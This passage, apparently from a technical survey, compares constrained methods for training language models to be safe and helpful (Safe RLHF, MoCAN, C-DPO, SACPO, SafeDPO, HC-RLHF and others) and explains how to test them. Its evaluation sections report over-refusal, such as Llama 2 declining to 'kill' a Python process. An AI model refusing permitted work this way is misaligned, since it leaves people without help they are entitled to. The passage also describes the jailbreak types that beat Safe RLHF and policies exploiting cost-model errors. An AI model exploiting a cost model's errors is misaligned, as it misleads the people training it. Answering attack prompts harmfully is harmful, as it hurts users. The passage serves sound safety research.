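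Their remedy, optimistic primal-dual optimization, makes each player react to a prediction of the other's next move. In each round, the algorithm predicts the next policy from the previous prediction of λ, and the next λ from the cost of the previously predicted policy. It then uses these predictions to update the actual policy and λ. In the game above, the players now spiral inwards and are about 40% closer to the solution after 100 steps.

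The optimistic update for λ is closely related to PID control. As long as λ stays above zero, the predicted λ used in the policy update is the learning rate times the sum of all past excesses, with the latest one counted twice. This is integral plus proportional control with equal coefficients. A developer can therefore implement the λ half of the optimistic method by adding a proportional term to an additive λ update. The other half, predicting the policy, is harder with a large network.

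The problem is less severe in RLHF than in the game, because RLHF has a KL penalty and the game has no counterpart to it. Adding one to the game, by subtracting βx²/2 from the first player's score, makes the ordinary updates converge too, provided the step size is smaller than β. With β = 0.2 and a step size of 0.1, they approach the solution about as fast as the optimistic updates. This is another reason to be careful about dropping the KL penalty in constrained training.

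Li and colleagues prove last-iterate convergence, which means that the final policy itself approaches the solution, not just the average of all policies. The proof assumes Slater's condition, bounded rewards, a reference policy that gives every response some probability, and a policy that can be any distribution over responses. For a neural network, they prove only that the last policy ends up within some distance of the solution, which depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent. Even with full convergence, the policy could exceed the limit during training.

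Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar lookahead step for problems where ordinary updates can cycle. They tested this step on a small synthetic problem. They also fine-tuned a language model for safety, but used ordinary updates. That model had 70 million parameters, a hundredth the size of the one in Safe RLHF.

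## What the constraint costs, and cheaper ways to impose it

Unlike ordinary PPO with a single reward, PPO-Lagrangian needs labels that mark responses as safe or harmful, a cost model, a second critic, and settings for the threshold and λ. Adding a safety score to the reward with a fixed weight also requires a second scoring model and comparisons to train it, so compared with that method, the constraint adds only the safety labels, the second critic and a different set of numbers to tune.

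### What Safe RLHF spent

Dai and colleagues spent about $70,000 on annotation and about $120,000 on training equipment for Safe RLHF. Each round took about two weeks of annotation, a week of quality control, and 10 to 20 hours of training on a server with eight NVIDIA A800 GPUs. These figures are for the whole project, and there are no matching figures for the same project without the constraint, so they don't show how much the constraint added.

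The three rounds produced about 95,000 pairs of responses, so annotation cost about 74 cents per pair. That paid for two rankings of every pair and a safety label for every response. A prompt with five responses has ten pairs, so it needs 20 rankings but only five labels. If annotators ranked each pair separately, labels made up about a fifth of their judgements, although each label required checking 14 categories of harm. The annotators earned an estimated $7 to $9 an hour, so the same work could cost several times as much in a country with higher wages.

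The computing was cheap by comparison. Three rounds of 10 to 20 hours on eight GPUs take 240 to 480 GPU-hours, which would cost less than $1,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. This estimate leaves out failed runs and the baselines that the team trained, but even ten times as much would be less than the cost of the equipment, which can also be used for other projects.

### A memory budget

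The constraint has a larger effect on memory, which determines whether a run fits on the available hardware. The budget below assumes that every network has 7 billion parameters. A frozen network takes 2 bytes per parameter, or 14 GB, and one being trained takes 16, or 112 GB. Of those 16 bytes, 2 hold the weight, 2 hold its gradient, and 12 are for the optimizer, which keeps a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. The budget leaves out activations, the intermediate results that a network stores during training, because they depend on batch size and response length.

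| Method | Trained networks | Frozen networks | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, one reward | policy, critic | reference, reward model | 252 GB |
| PPO, fixed-weight sum | policy, critic | reference, reward model, safety model | 266 GB |
| PPO-Lagrangian | policy, two critics | reference, reward model, cost model | 378 GB |
| GRPO, one reward | policy | reference, reward model | 140 GB |
| GRPO with a cost model | policy | reference, reward model, cost model | 154 GB |

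With PPO, the constraint raises memory use by 50%, from 252 to 378 GB. The second critic accounts for 112 of the extra 126 GB. GRPO has no critics, so the constraint adds only the cost model, and memory use rises by 10%, to 154 GB. A fixed-weight sum of two scores also needs 154 GB under GRPO, so the constraint takes no more memory than the sum.

The eight A800s that Dai and colleagues used have 640 GB of memory, enough for PPO-Lagrangian with room for activations. Four A800s have 320 GB, which would hold the networks for ordinary PPO but not for PPO-Lagrangian. A developer with four could have the two critics share one network with separate outputs for reward and cost. This reduces the total to 266 GB, but learning to predict one score might interfere with learning to predict the other.

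The amount of computation follows the same pattern. By a common rule of thumb, running a network takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and a training update takes about six. With one update per token, PPO needs about 20 operations per parameter and PPO-Lagrangian about 30, or 50% more. Adding the constraint to GRPO raises its total from 12 to 14. Running time should increase by a smaller percentage, because the policy generates responses one token at a time, which is slow, and the constraint doesn't change that step. Safe RLHF's training times varied between 10 and 20 hours, depending on response length.

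The computation needed for tuning is harder to estimate. A constrained PPO run takes at most about one and a half times as much computation as an ordinary run, which is less than two runs with different fixed weights. But a developer may also need several constrained runs to find a good threshold, starting λ and learning rate for λ. The constraint saves computation only if those settings carry over between projects better than a fixed weight does.

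### Finding λ before training

The multiplier λ has to change during training only because its correct value is unknown. Huang and colleagues calculate it in advance, then train the policy once with λ fixed. Their method, MoCAN (model-based constrained alignment via dualization), still uses a reward model and a cost model, but only before training.

MoCAN requires the trained policy's average cost to be at least a margin of b points below the reference model's, which is the same as setting the threshold at the reference model's average cost minus b. The margin works even with a cost model trained only on rankings. If such a model scores every response to one prompt three points too high, the error raises both averages by the same amount and cancels out.

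The method has four steps.

1. The reference model writes many responses to each of a set of prompts, and the reward and cost models score them.
2. For a trial value of λ, the program weights each response by exp((reward − λ × cost) / β) and scales the weights for each prompt to add up to 1. By the closed form, the weighted average cost estimates what a policy trained at that λ would have.
3. The program raises λ if the estimate is above the threshold and lowers it if it is below, until the two agree or λ reaches zero.
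4. The developer trains the policy once, using reward − λ × cost as the only score.

In the three-response example, step 1 would produce roughly equal numbers of refusals, safe help and harmful help, and steps 2 and 3 would give a λ of about 0.33. The saved scores can be reused for other thresholds and values of β, so a developer can see how λ depends on the threshold before any training.

For step 4, Huang and colleagues use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and needs no critic. The closed form gives the best policy for any score. DPO uses it in reverse, so that the policy's own probabilities imply a score:

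score of y = β × log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it drops out when two responses are compared. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

−log σ(β log(π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺)) − β log(π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻)))

where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the other. Reducing this loss makes y⁺ more likely relative to y⁻, with the reference model as the starting point. MoCAN takes existing pairs and chooses the preferred response in each at random. The probability of choosing a response depends on how far its combined score is ahead, as it would for a human annotator under the Bradley-Terry model.

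DPO holds only the policy and the reference model in memory, which take 126 GB in the budget above. The policy doesn't generate any responses during training. With λ fixed, PPO would also work and would need only one critic, because there is only one score to predict.

### How well the calculated λ works

Huang and colleagues tested MoCAN on Alpaca-7B, with the reward and cost models from the first round of Safe RLHF. They sampled 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, then calculated λ and trained a policy for each of eight margins. A positive margin in the table means the policy had a lower average cost than the reference model.

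| λ | Predicted margin | Measured margin (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions fall within the measured interval (one at its upper end), and the other two policies were slightly safer than predicted. This is good evidence that the calculation finds roughly the right λ. It is weaker evidence about harm, because the same cost model made the predictions and measured the results. When GPT-4 Turbo compared the responses instead, MoCAN's policies were safer at any given level of helpfulness than those of the other methods tested, including Safe RLHF's first-round policy.

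The number of responses per prompt matters more than the number of prompts. The calculated λ stabilized at about 600 prompts, but it was too high with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially for large margins. This is probably because β is small (0.1). A response whose combined score is half a point higher than another's gets about 148 times the weight (exp(5)), so the estimate for each prompt depends on very few of the sampled responses. A small sample often lacks the very safe responses that a trained policy could learn to give, and the calculation compensates with a higher λ.

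MoCAN lacks the correction that an adjustable multiplier provides. If training stops short of the best policy for the chosen λ, or the new policy's responses differ from the reference model's, the average cost can miss the threshold and the procedure won't correct it. The remedy is to measure the cost after training and, if necessary, train again with another λ. Huang and colleagues also prove that any violation of the true limit caused by errors in the cost model is at most proportional to the size of those errors. The bound covers errors on the reference model's responses, not on the responses the policy learns later.

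Training MoCAN took about 15 hours on a single A6000 GPU with 48 GB of memory. Huang and colleagues believed that nobody had reported Safe RLHF's running time, and guessed it was 40 to 60 hours. The published figure is 10 to 20 hours a round on eight GPUs, or 80 to 160 GPU-hours. MoCAN therefore used about a tenth to a fifth as many GPU-hours as one round of Safe RLHF, on a cheaper GPU.

Part of that saving comes from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Huang and colleagues used for training. LoRA freezes the network and trains small matrices added to it. A 7-billion-parameter policy then needs about 14 GB instead of 112, and the frozen weights also serve as the reference model. Full DPO training needs 126 GB and would not have fit on their GPU. By the same accounting, PPO-Lagrangian with LoRA would need about 70 GB: 14 for the policy and reference model together, and 14 each for the reward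 model, the cost model and the two critics. LoRA therefore reduces memory more than switching between any of the methods described here, and it works with every method that trains a policy.

### Doing without the scoring models

PECAN, the second method from Huang and colleagues, needs neither a reward model nor a cost model. It first uses DPO to train one policy on helpfulness comparisons and another on safety comparisons. A response's score under each policy is the logarithm of the ratio of that policy's probability for the response to the reference model's. PECAN uses these scores to calculate λ, as MoCAN does, and trains a third policy on the combined scores.

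PECAN therefore replaces two scoring models with two extra policies of the same size, which is a saving only if the developer already has them. The implied safety score also has no meaningful zero, because it contains the unknown term β log Z, so a developer can set a margin over the reference model but not an absolute limit. PECAN did slightly worse than MoCAN in the GPT-4 Turbo comparison. Huang and colleagues found that the implied scores predicted human preferences less reliably than the trained reward and cost models.

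Every method that learns about harm only from comparisons shares PECAN's problem with the zero point of the cost scale. Comparisons are enough to train a policy at a given λ, because any part of the cost shared by all responses to a prompt cancels out, but they can't show whether λ is right. That depends on the average cost, which includes the shared part. The DPO-based methods deal with this in different ways.

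### Repeating DPO until the threshold is met

C-DPO (constrained DPO), from Liu, Zheng and Sun's *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), keeps the cost model and measures the policy's average cost directly. It starts with a guess for λ, relabels a set of response pairs by reward − λ × cost, and trains a policy on them with DPO. The policy then writes responses, the cost model scores them, and λ goes up or down according to the difference between their average cost and the threshold. After a set number of repetitions, C-DPO returns the policy with the highest reward among those that met the threshold.

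Replacing PPO with DPO removes both critics and makes training much simpler to run, but every update of λ requires a complete DPO run. PPO-Lagrangian updates λ hundreds of times within one run. MoCAN avoids these repeated runs by estimating the cost from the reference model's responses.

Liu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 15,000 pairs with a threshold of 0, using one 40 GB A100 GPU. They scored five responses to each of 2,000 test prompts. The last column below estimates the share of responses with a positive cost, assuming costs follow a bell curve with the reported spread.

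| Policy | Average reward | Average cost | Spread of cost | Estimated harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 1.78 | 10.63 | 19.72 | 71% |
| DPO for helpfulness | 6.16 | 12.45 | 18.63 | 75% |
| Safe RLHF, round 1 | 0.39 | −11.64 | 10.14 | 13% |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 | 12.41 | 22% |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 | 16.70 | 49% |

Liu and colleagues call the policy with λ = 0.4 optimal because it has the higher reward of the two C-DPO policies and still meets the threshold of 0 on average cost. But with an average cost of −0.58 and a spread of 16.70, it probably gives harmful responses almost half the time. That estimate is rough because real costs don't follow a bell curve exactly, but this is clearly safety compensation. The problem is the threshold on average cost, which would have allowed the same result under PPO-Lagrangian.

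The comparison with Safe RLHF doesn't show that C-DPO finds a better trade-off. Safe RLHF's policy started from Alpaca-7B, which is based on the original LLaMA, while C-DPO's started from the newer Llama 2. The two policies also ended at very different average costs, and one would expect a safer policy to have a lower reward.

### One goal after the other

SACPO trains for helpfulness first and for safety afterwards. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, show that in theory this gives the same policy as training for both at once. If π_r is the best policy for helpfulness alone, the solution of the constrained problem is

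π(y) = π_r(y) × exp(−λ × c(y) / β) / Y

where Y makes the probabilities add up to 1. The result follows from the closed form, because the exponential of a sum is a product, and one factor can be applied after the other. In the three-response example, training for helpfulness gives refusal, safe help and harmful help in the ratio 1 : 2.72 : 7.39. With λ = 0.33, the second step multiplies these by 1.93, 1.39 and 0.52, which leads to the familiar 20%, 40% and 40%.

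The second step is ordinary DPO on safety comparisons, except that the helpful policy π_r replaces the reference model and the KL weight is β/λ instead of β. A larger λ therefore weakens the penalty for moving away from π_r.

Neither step needs a reward model, a cost model or a critic. The two datasets can contain different prompts, and either step can use another algorithm instead of DPO. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), for example, needs only single responses marked as desirable or undesirable, so a developer with safety labels but no safety comparisons could still use SACPO. The proof requires the usual KL penalty and assumes that the first step reaches the best policy for helpfulness.

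SACPO's theory includes a threshold, but its algorithm contains only the ratio β/λ, which the developer has to choose. This explains why Peng and colleagues found that SACPO's published settings gave a low average cost with one starting model and a high one with another. Wachi and colleagues also offer P-SACPO, which adjusts the balance with less computation by merging the parameters of trained models instead of training again. The behaviour of a merged model is hard to predict, so a developer has to measure harm and helpfulness for each mixture, but this is still much quicker than a training run for each value of λ.

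PD-DPO, Du and colleagues' primal-dual version of DPO, adds a way to update λ. It also begins by training a policy for helpfulness alone and then trains on safety comparisons. In the Bradley-Terry model for harm, the probability that annotators find y⁻ more harmful than y⁺ depends on the difference in cost. Solving SACPO's formula for the cost gives

c(y⁻) − c(y⁺) = (β/λ) × [log(π(y⁺) / π_r(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π_r(y⁻))]

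and putting this into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the same training objective as SACPO's second step. The difference is that PD-DPO repeats the step with new values of λ. For each update it has to know whether the current policy's responses are harmful on average, and comparisons don't contain that information. The method therefore needs yes-or-no judgements of newly written responses. It does without a trained cost model, but people or an automatic judge have to do part of the cost model's work.

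### Removing λ as well

*SafeDPO* (2025) drops the multiplier by returning to the stricter problem in which every response must be safe. The best policy for that problem gives harmful responses zero probability and otherwise follows the closed form for helpfulness. In the three-response example, this policy gives safe help 73% of the time and refuses 27% of the time.

To train towards this policy, SafeDPO changes the data instead of the objective. It starts from helpfulness comparisons in which each response is also labeled safe or harmful. If the preferred response is harmful and the other is safe, it swaps them. If both are harmful, it discards the pair. It leaves all other pairs unchanged, then runs DPO once on the result. An additional setting increases the required gap between the two responses when one is safe and the other is harmful.

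SafeDPO needs no reward model, cost model, safety ranking or λ, so it takes the fewest resources to train of these methods. It treats all harmful responses alike, so it can't teach the model to prefer a mildly harmful response to a very harmful one. It also wastes data when the starting model is unsafe. In the first round of Safe RLHF, both responses were harmful in 44% of the pairs. SafeDPO would have discarded all of these, including every pair for any prompt that the model always answered harmfully. Its guarantee of zero harm is theoretical and assumes unlimited data and a policy that can represent any distribution.

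### A fixed penalty above the threshold

CS-RLHF keeps both scoring models but replaces the multiplier with a fixed weight, written ρ here, on cost above the threshold. If the penalty applies to the average cost, the policy maximizes

average of r − β × KL(policy, reference) − ρ × max(average of c − d, 0)

A policy within the threshold incurs no penalty, so it gets no extra credit for becoming even safer. Under the theory of exact penalties, which CS-RLHF draws on, any penalty weight ρ above the correct multiplier λ gives exactly the constrained solution, because a policy that exceeds the threshold by one point gains at most λ and loses ρ.

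In the three-response example, the correct λ is 0.33. With ρ = 0.2, the penalty is too weak, and the average cost settles at 0.37 instead of 0. With ρ = 1, the average cost is exactly 0, whereas a fixed multiplier of 1 would lower it to −1.28 and make the policy refuse 47% of the time. The developer only needs to choose a ρ that is certainly higher than the correct λ, such as the bound that Du and colleagues use, which is 1.13 in the example.

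A very large ρ causes trouble in practice because the penalty switches on at full strength when the measured average rises above the threshold and off when it falls below. Near the threshold, noise in each batch is enough to switch it back and forth. The penalty still allows safety compensation because it applies only to the average.

Applying the penalty to each response separately, as ρ × max(c − d, 0), prevents safe responses from offsetting harmful ones. This version is similar to RePO with a constant λ. No finite ρ eliminates harmful responses in this version, because the KL penalty leaves every response with a nonzero probability.

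| ρ, applied to each response | Harmful help |
|---|---|
| 0 | 67% |
| 0.33 | 51% |
| 1 | 21% |
| 1.82 | 5% |
| 2.64 | 1% |

The right ρ now depends on the share of harmful responses that the developer can accept, and on how much more helpful the harmful responses are than the harmless ones. The developer has to tune it like any other fixed weight. But the combined score no longer changes during training, so a single critic can predict it, and PPO needs 266 GB of memory instead of 378 GB.

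### Applying the trade-off when the model answers

LARA, the method Chittepu and colleagues used for their threshold sweep, picks the response with the highest reward − λ × cost out of 20, instead of training the policy. A developer can change λ at any time or use different values for different groups of users, and can apply the method to a model without modifying its weights.

LARA moves computation from training to use. Every answer requires generating 20 responses and scoring each with both the reward model and the cost model. If the three networks are the same size, this takes about 60 times as much computation as writing a single response. By the rule of thumb above, training with PPO-Lagrangian on 100,000 responses takes about as much computation as answering 25,000 prompts with LARA. LARA therefore suits experiments and services with few users. The wait for an answer grows less than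 the computation, because the 20 responses can be generated in parallel and a scoring model processes a whole response at once.

Selection also limits how much the model's behaviour can change. Choosing among 20 responses makes any particular response at most 20 times as likely as before. If the model gives a safe and helpful answer to some prompt once in 200 attempts, LARA returns such an answer at most 10% of the time.

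LARA selects one response, so its choice for a given prompt can switch abruptly as λ changes, as a trained policy's choice can when β is very small. Picking the highest-scoring of 20 responses also favours those that the scoring models overrate, so errors in the cost model can do damage even when no policy is trained.

### Comparing the methods

The memory figures below are for 7-billion-parameter networks without LoRA, under the same assumptions as before. For the DPO-based methods, they also assume that the scoring models have finished running before training starts.

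| Method | Cost model | How λ is set | Memory | Main sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | yes | from measured cost, during training | 378 GB | – |
| GRPO with a cost model | yes | from measured cost, during training | 154 GB | separate credit for each token |
| MoCAN | yes, before training | calculated from samples | 126 GB | correction during training |
| PECAN | no | calculated from samples | 126 GB, three runs | absolute threshold |
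| C-DPO | yes, between runs | from measured cost, between runs | 126 GB, many runs | speed of adjustment |
| SACPO | no | by the developer | 126 GB, two runs | threshold |
| PD-DPO | no, but judgements of new responses | from those judgements, between runs | 126 GB, several runs | speed of adjustment |
| SafeDPO | no, but safety labels | no λ | 126 GB | severity of harm |
| CS-RLHF, penalty on each response | yes | fixed weight ρ | 266 GB | automatic adjustment |
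| LARA | yes, for every answer | calculated from samples | 42 GB in use | cheap answers |

GRPO with a cost model needs only 28 GB more memory than DPO, so memory alone is a weak reason to choose DPO. DPO saves more by not generating responses from the policy during training.

DPO's main weakness for safety is that the policy learns from pairs of responses that another model wrote earlier. If a harmful kind of response is missing from those pairs, training can't correct it, even if the policy begins to produce it. PPO and GRPO score the policy's current responses, so they can lower the probability of a harmful kind as soon as it appears, provided that the cost model detects it. A developer who uses DPO can reduce the problem by repeatedly collecting new pairs from the trained policy and training on them, but each round requires some of the generation and labelling that DPO was meant to avoid.

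## Checking that the trained model meets the threshold

An average cost below the threshold at the end of training is weak evidence that a policy is safe. The policy was trained to lower the cost model's scores, so it may have learned to exploit that model's errors. The training prompts are also only the developer's guess at what users will ask.

With PPO-Lagrangian, the logged figure is a moving average, so it mixes responses from several versions of the policy, although the developer releases only one. The figure also depends on the sampling settings. Dai and colleagues trained at a temperature of 1.2, but for their model-based comparison they used greedy search, which always takes the most probable next token. A policy that answers a prompt harmfully one time in ten may never do so under greedy search. A test should use the same sampling settings as the released model.

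### What to measure

| Measurement | Prompts | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | held-out prompts like those expected in use | cost model |
| Violation rate | the same held-out prompts | people, or an automatic judge checked against them |
| Violation rate under attack | prompts written to get around safety training | people |
| Refusal rate | harmless prompts, including some with alarming words | automatic judge |

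Comparing the first two rows helps to locate a fault. If the average cost is higher on held-out prompts than in training, the policy's behaviour has not generalised to new prompts. If the average cost is acceptable but people find many harmful responses, either the cost model is failing to detect them or very safe responses are offsetting them in the average. Held-out prompts should not include rewordings of training prompts. A developer who uses any held-out prompts to choose between checkpoints needs a fresh set for the final test.

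Human review matters most for judging harm. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a large audit of language models, compared two automatic judges. Their measurements of needless refusal correlated at 0.990, but their measurements of harmful compliance correlated at only 0.356 because they disagreed about borderline responses. A single automatic judge is therefore probably good enough for counting refusals, but not for deciding whether a borderline answer is harmful.

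If labelling everything by hand is too expensive, people can label a sample to measure the judge's errors. The corrected violation rate is

(share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a judge flags 7% of responses, catches 90% of harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. The corrected rate of harmful responses is 2.4%, so about two thirds of the flags are false alarms.

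The four kinds of attack prompt that worked against Dai and colleagues' models are a useful start. The first kind asked the model to play a role, the second asked for the advantages of something harmful, and the third hid a harmful instruction among other commands or demanded a fixed output format. With the fourth kind, the model refused but gave harmful information in the same response. For example, when asked about the ideal murder weapon, the first-round model declined to answer but then discussed which weapons would suit. A judge that only looks for a refusal would pass this response.

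Attackers can also try the same prompt repeatedly. If a prompt has a 2% chance of producing a harmful response, 50 attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one. An attack test should therefore sample each prompt many times and report the share of prompts for which at least one attempt succeeds.

### How many prompts

If a policy gives no harmful response to 300 independent prompts, its violation rate is probably below 1%. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of seeing no violations would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the result supports a bound of 1% at 95% confidence. In general, seeing no violations in n prompts supports an upper bound of about 3/n at the same confidence. If there are any violations, it takes more prompts to support the same bound.

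| Harmful responses found | Prompts needed to support a rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 |
| 1 | 475 |
| 2 | 630 |
| 3 | 775 |
| 12 | 1,950 |

A small test also rejects many good policies. A policy with a true violation rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of answering 300 prompts without one. With 2,000 prompts and up to 12 violations allowed, it passes about 79% of the time.

These figures hold only if the responses are independent. Ten responses to each of 30 prompts give much less information than one response to each of 300, because a prompt that produces one harmful response often produces more. If responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 responses give only about as much information as 55 independent ones. The result also applies only to prompts like those in the test, so testing 300 ordinary questions provides no bound on the violation rate under attack.

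### Refusals of harmless requests

A policy can pass every harm test by refusing, so the violation rate means little without a refusal rate. In *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025), one version of Mistral 7B, trained for safety without any examples of safe requests, scored 5.63 on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests where lower is better. But it complied with only half of 210 benign requests worded to look like attacks. Another version, trained with a different safety method, scored 33.13 on HarmBench but complied with 98.4% of the benign requests. A limit on harm alone would favour the first version, although neither was trained with a constrained method.

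XSTest and OR-Bench are the usual tests. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), people wrote XSTest's 250 harmless prompts by hand and experts checked them. A language model wrote the 1,319 OR-Bench prompts used in that work around toxic words, and several other models checked them. A typical XSTest prompt asks how to kill a Python process (a running program). Llama 2 refused on the grounds that it could not help harm "any living being, including a Python process".

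Searching for phrases such as "I cannot" misses many refusals. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) instead has GPT-4o classify each response and counts a polite explanation that redirects the user as a refusal. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) separates direct from indirect refusals and counts both. Its version of XSTest has 214 safe prompts instead of 250, so published refusal rates are not always comparable.

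One benchmark is not enough, because *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found several models that refused far more often on XSTest than on OR-Bench. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) notes that XSTest may also be getting too easy for the strongest models. The paper adds 600 toxic prompts from OR-Bench as a control, because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the harmless prompts. A developer should also include ordinary requests from the intended use, such as medical questions for a health service, and keep all test prompts out of training.

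### What Safe RLHF achieved

Dai and colleagues built their own evaluation set from prompts written for the 14 categories of harm, prompts from public datasets that they had kept out of training, and a tenth of the prompts from each round of attacks. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% after three rounds of Safe RLHF.

People and GPT-4 also compared the models' responses in pairs, and the researchers converted the results into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. A model with a 400-point lead has ten-to-one odds of being preferred. The last column below shows how often, by that scale, the judge would be expected to prefer the third-round model to Alpaca-7B.

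| Quality | Judge | Elo gain | Preference for the third-round model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | people | 363.86 | 89% |
| Helpfulness | GPT-4 | 244.91 | 80% |
| Harmlessness | people | 237.98 | 80% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-4 | 268.31 | 82% |

The gain in helpfulness is good evidence that the policy did not become safe by refusing everything. But GPT-4's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness overlap, because its instructions for judging harmlessness also included favouring responses that do what the user asked. The human ratings are more informative, but they come from crowdworkers on the same project that supplied the training labels. Any harm left out of the project's guidelines would be missing from both the cost model and the test.

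Dai and colleagues report no test on harmless requests, and one of their examples suggests why such a test would have been useful. When a prompt asked for the advantages of restricting access to education, the second-round model argued that selective admission maintains standards, and the researchers counted this answer as a successful attack. The third-round model refused to name any advantages, although someone preparing for a debate could reasonably have asked the same question.

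The fall from 53.08% to 2.45% can't be attributed to the constraint alone, because the data and both scoring models also changed between rounds, and the number of attack prompts rose from none to 464 and then to 636. A policy trained with a fixed weight on the same data might also have become much safer, but the paper reports no such policy trained through all three rounds.

### The comparison with fixed weights

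The comparison that comes closest to testing the constraint itself is between Safe RLHF and training with seven fixed weights on cost (0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100). Dai and colleagues measured how often each policy's responses beat Alpaca-7B's on helpfulness and on harmlessness. Weights of 5 and above improved harmlessness at the expense of helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 and below did the opposite. Safe RLHF did better than even the most balanced fixed weight. The researchers chose the best checkpoint of every method in the same way, so checkpoint selection did not give Safe RLHF an advantage.

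Besides leaving gaps between the weights tested, the comparison scales the combined scores differently. The fixed-weight runs used reward − weight × cost, whereas Safe RLHF divides its combined score by 1 + λ. With a weight of 5 and the same KL setting, the KL penalty is a sixth as strong relative to the combined score as it is in Safe RLHF at λ = 5. The fixed-weight policy is therefore freer to drift and exploit the scoring models, unless the researchers made a correction that the paper does not mention.

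A better control would train a new policy with the weight fixed from the start at the value where λ settled in the constrained run. Both runs would need the same data, the same scaling and several random seeds. In theory the two policies should be nearly identical. If the constrained policy were still better, the changes in λ during training would be helping in some way the theory doesn't capture.

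### Later tests of Safe RLHF models

Later researchers measured much higher rates of harm, mostly on harder prompts and in papers promoting their own methods. Peng and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge the released model when they tested RePO. Pandit and colleagues ran three further tests, one of them on 120 jailbreak prompts. On XSTest's 200 harmful prompts, human evaluators counted 179 of the Safe RLHF policy's responses as correct refusals. In another test, their classifier rated 786 of 1,000 responses safe, but human experts found 72 of those unsafe. The harmful share was at least 7.2%, and up to 28.6% if every response the classifier rejected was harmful.

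| Test of a Safe RLHF policy | Judge | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF's own evaluation set | crowdworkers | 2.45% |
| XSTest, harmful prompts | human evaluators | 10.5% |
| 1,000 prompts from Pandit and colleagues' test set | classifier and human experts | 7.2% to 28.6% |
| Mostly dangerous, hateful or malicious requests | GPT-4o | 48.8% |
| 120 jailbreak prompts | classifier | 81.7% |

The first figure belongs to the third-round model, and the others may come from earlier versions. The last one probably overstates the harm, because Pandit and colleagues trained their classifier on strict labels. Using that classifier also favours their own method, CS-RLHF, which trained against it and failed on only 14 of the 120 prompts. Still, the figures vary too much for 2.45% to be a general estimate of how often the model gives harmful responses. In one failure, the model called money laundering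 highly illegal and then suggested passing the money through a series of accounts. Dai and colleagues had already found this mixture of refusal and harmful detail in their first-round model.

XSTest also provides the missing evidence on harmless requests. Human evaluators accepted 221 of the Safe RLHF policy's 250 responses, which puts its rate of needless refusal at 11.6%. With 250 prompts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 16%. CS-RLHF's rate was 10.0%, a difference of only four prompts. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* reports 4.22% for Llama-3-8B and 0.44% for Qwen-2.5-7B, but these models are newer and the judge was different. Safe RLHF's policy therefore seems somewhat too cautious on harmless prompts while remaining easy to attack, and no single threshold on average cost would fix both problems.

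### HC-RLHF: making the test part of the method

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) present HC-RLHF, a method with a final test built into the training procedure. The method comes from some of the researchers behind LARA.

1. The developer chooses a threshold τ for the average cost and an acceptable probability of error δ, then sets aside some prompts for the final test.
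2. The program trains a policy on the remaining prompts under a pessimistic limit: average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ.
3. The trained policy answers the m held-out prompts, and the cost model scores the answers.
4. The program computes an upper confidence bound on the average cost, which is the measured average + t × standard deviation / √m. The number t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on δ.
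5. If the bound is at or below τ, the program returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model.

Chittepu and colleagues used δ = 0.1 and 4,000 held-out prompts, which makes t about 1.28. If costs have a standard deviation of 10, the bound is 0.20 above the measured average cost, so with τ = 0 a policy passes if its average is −0.20 or lower. The paper's pseudocode always compares the bound with 0, so anyone using another τ has to subtract it from the costs first.

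The limit in training is much stricter than the final test. K is the sum of 4t/√(batch size) and 2t/√m, and Chittepu and colleagues chose the multipliers 4 and 2 by experiment. With a batch of 128 responses, K is about 0.50, so if the standard deviation is 10, the average cost during training has to be about 5 points below τ. This margin is there because many policies are tried on the same data during training, and some of them look safe by luck.

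A policy can also meet the pessimistic limit by making its costs more uniform, which leaves less room for very safe responses to offset harmful ones. But the update penalizes distance from the average in both directions. With K = 0.5, once a response's cost is more than two standard deviations below the average, making the response even safer worsens its score.

### What the guarantee covers

Chittepu and colleagues prove that the probability of HC-RLHF returning a policy whose true average cost is above τ is at most δ. The proof assumes that the test prompts are independent and come from the same distribution as the prompts in use, and that the sample average follows a normal distribution. The normality assumption is reasonable for 4,000 prompts. A developer who doesn't want to assume normality can use Hoeffding's inequality, which instead requires costs to stay within a known range. For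 costs between −20 and 20, this raises the margin in the final test from 0.20 to 0.68.

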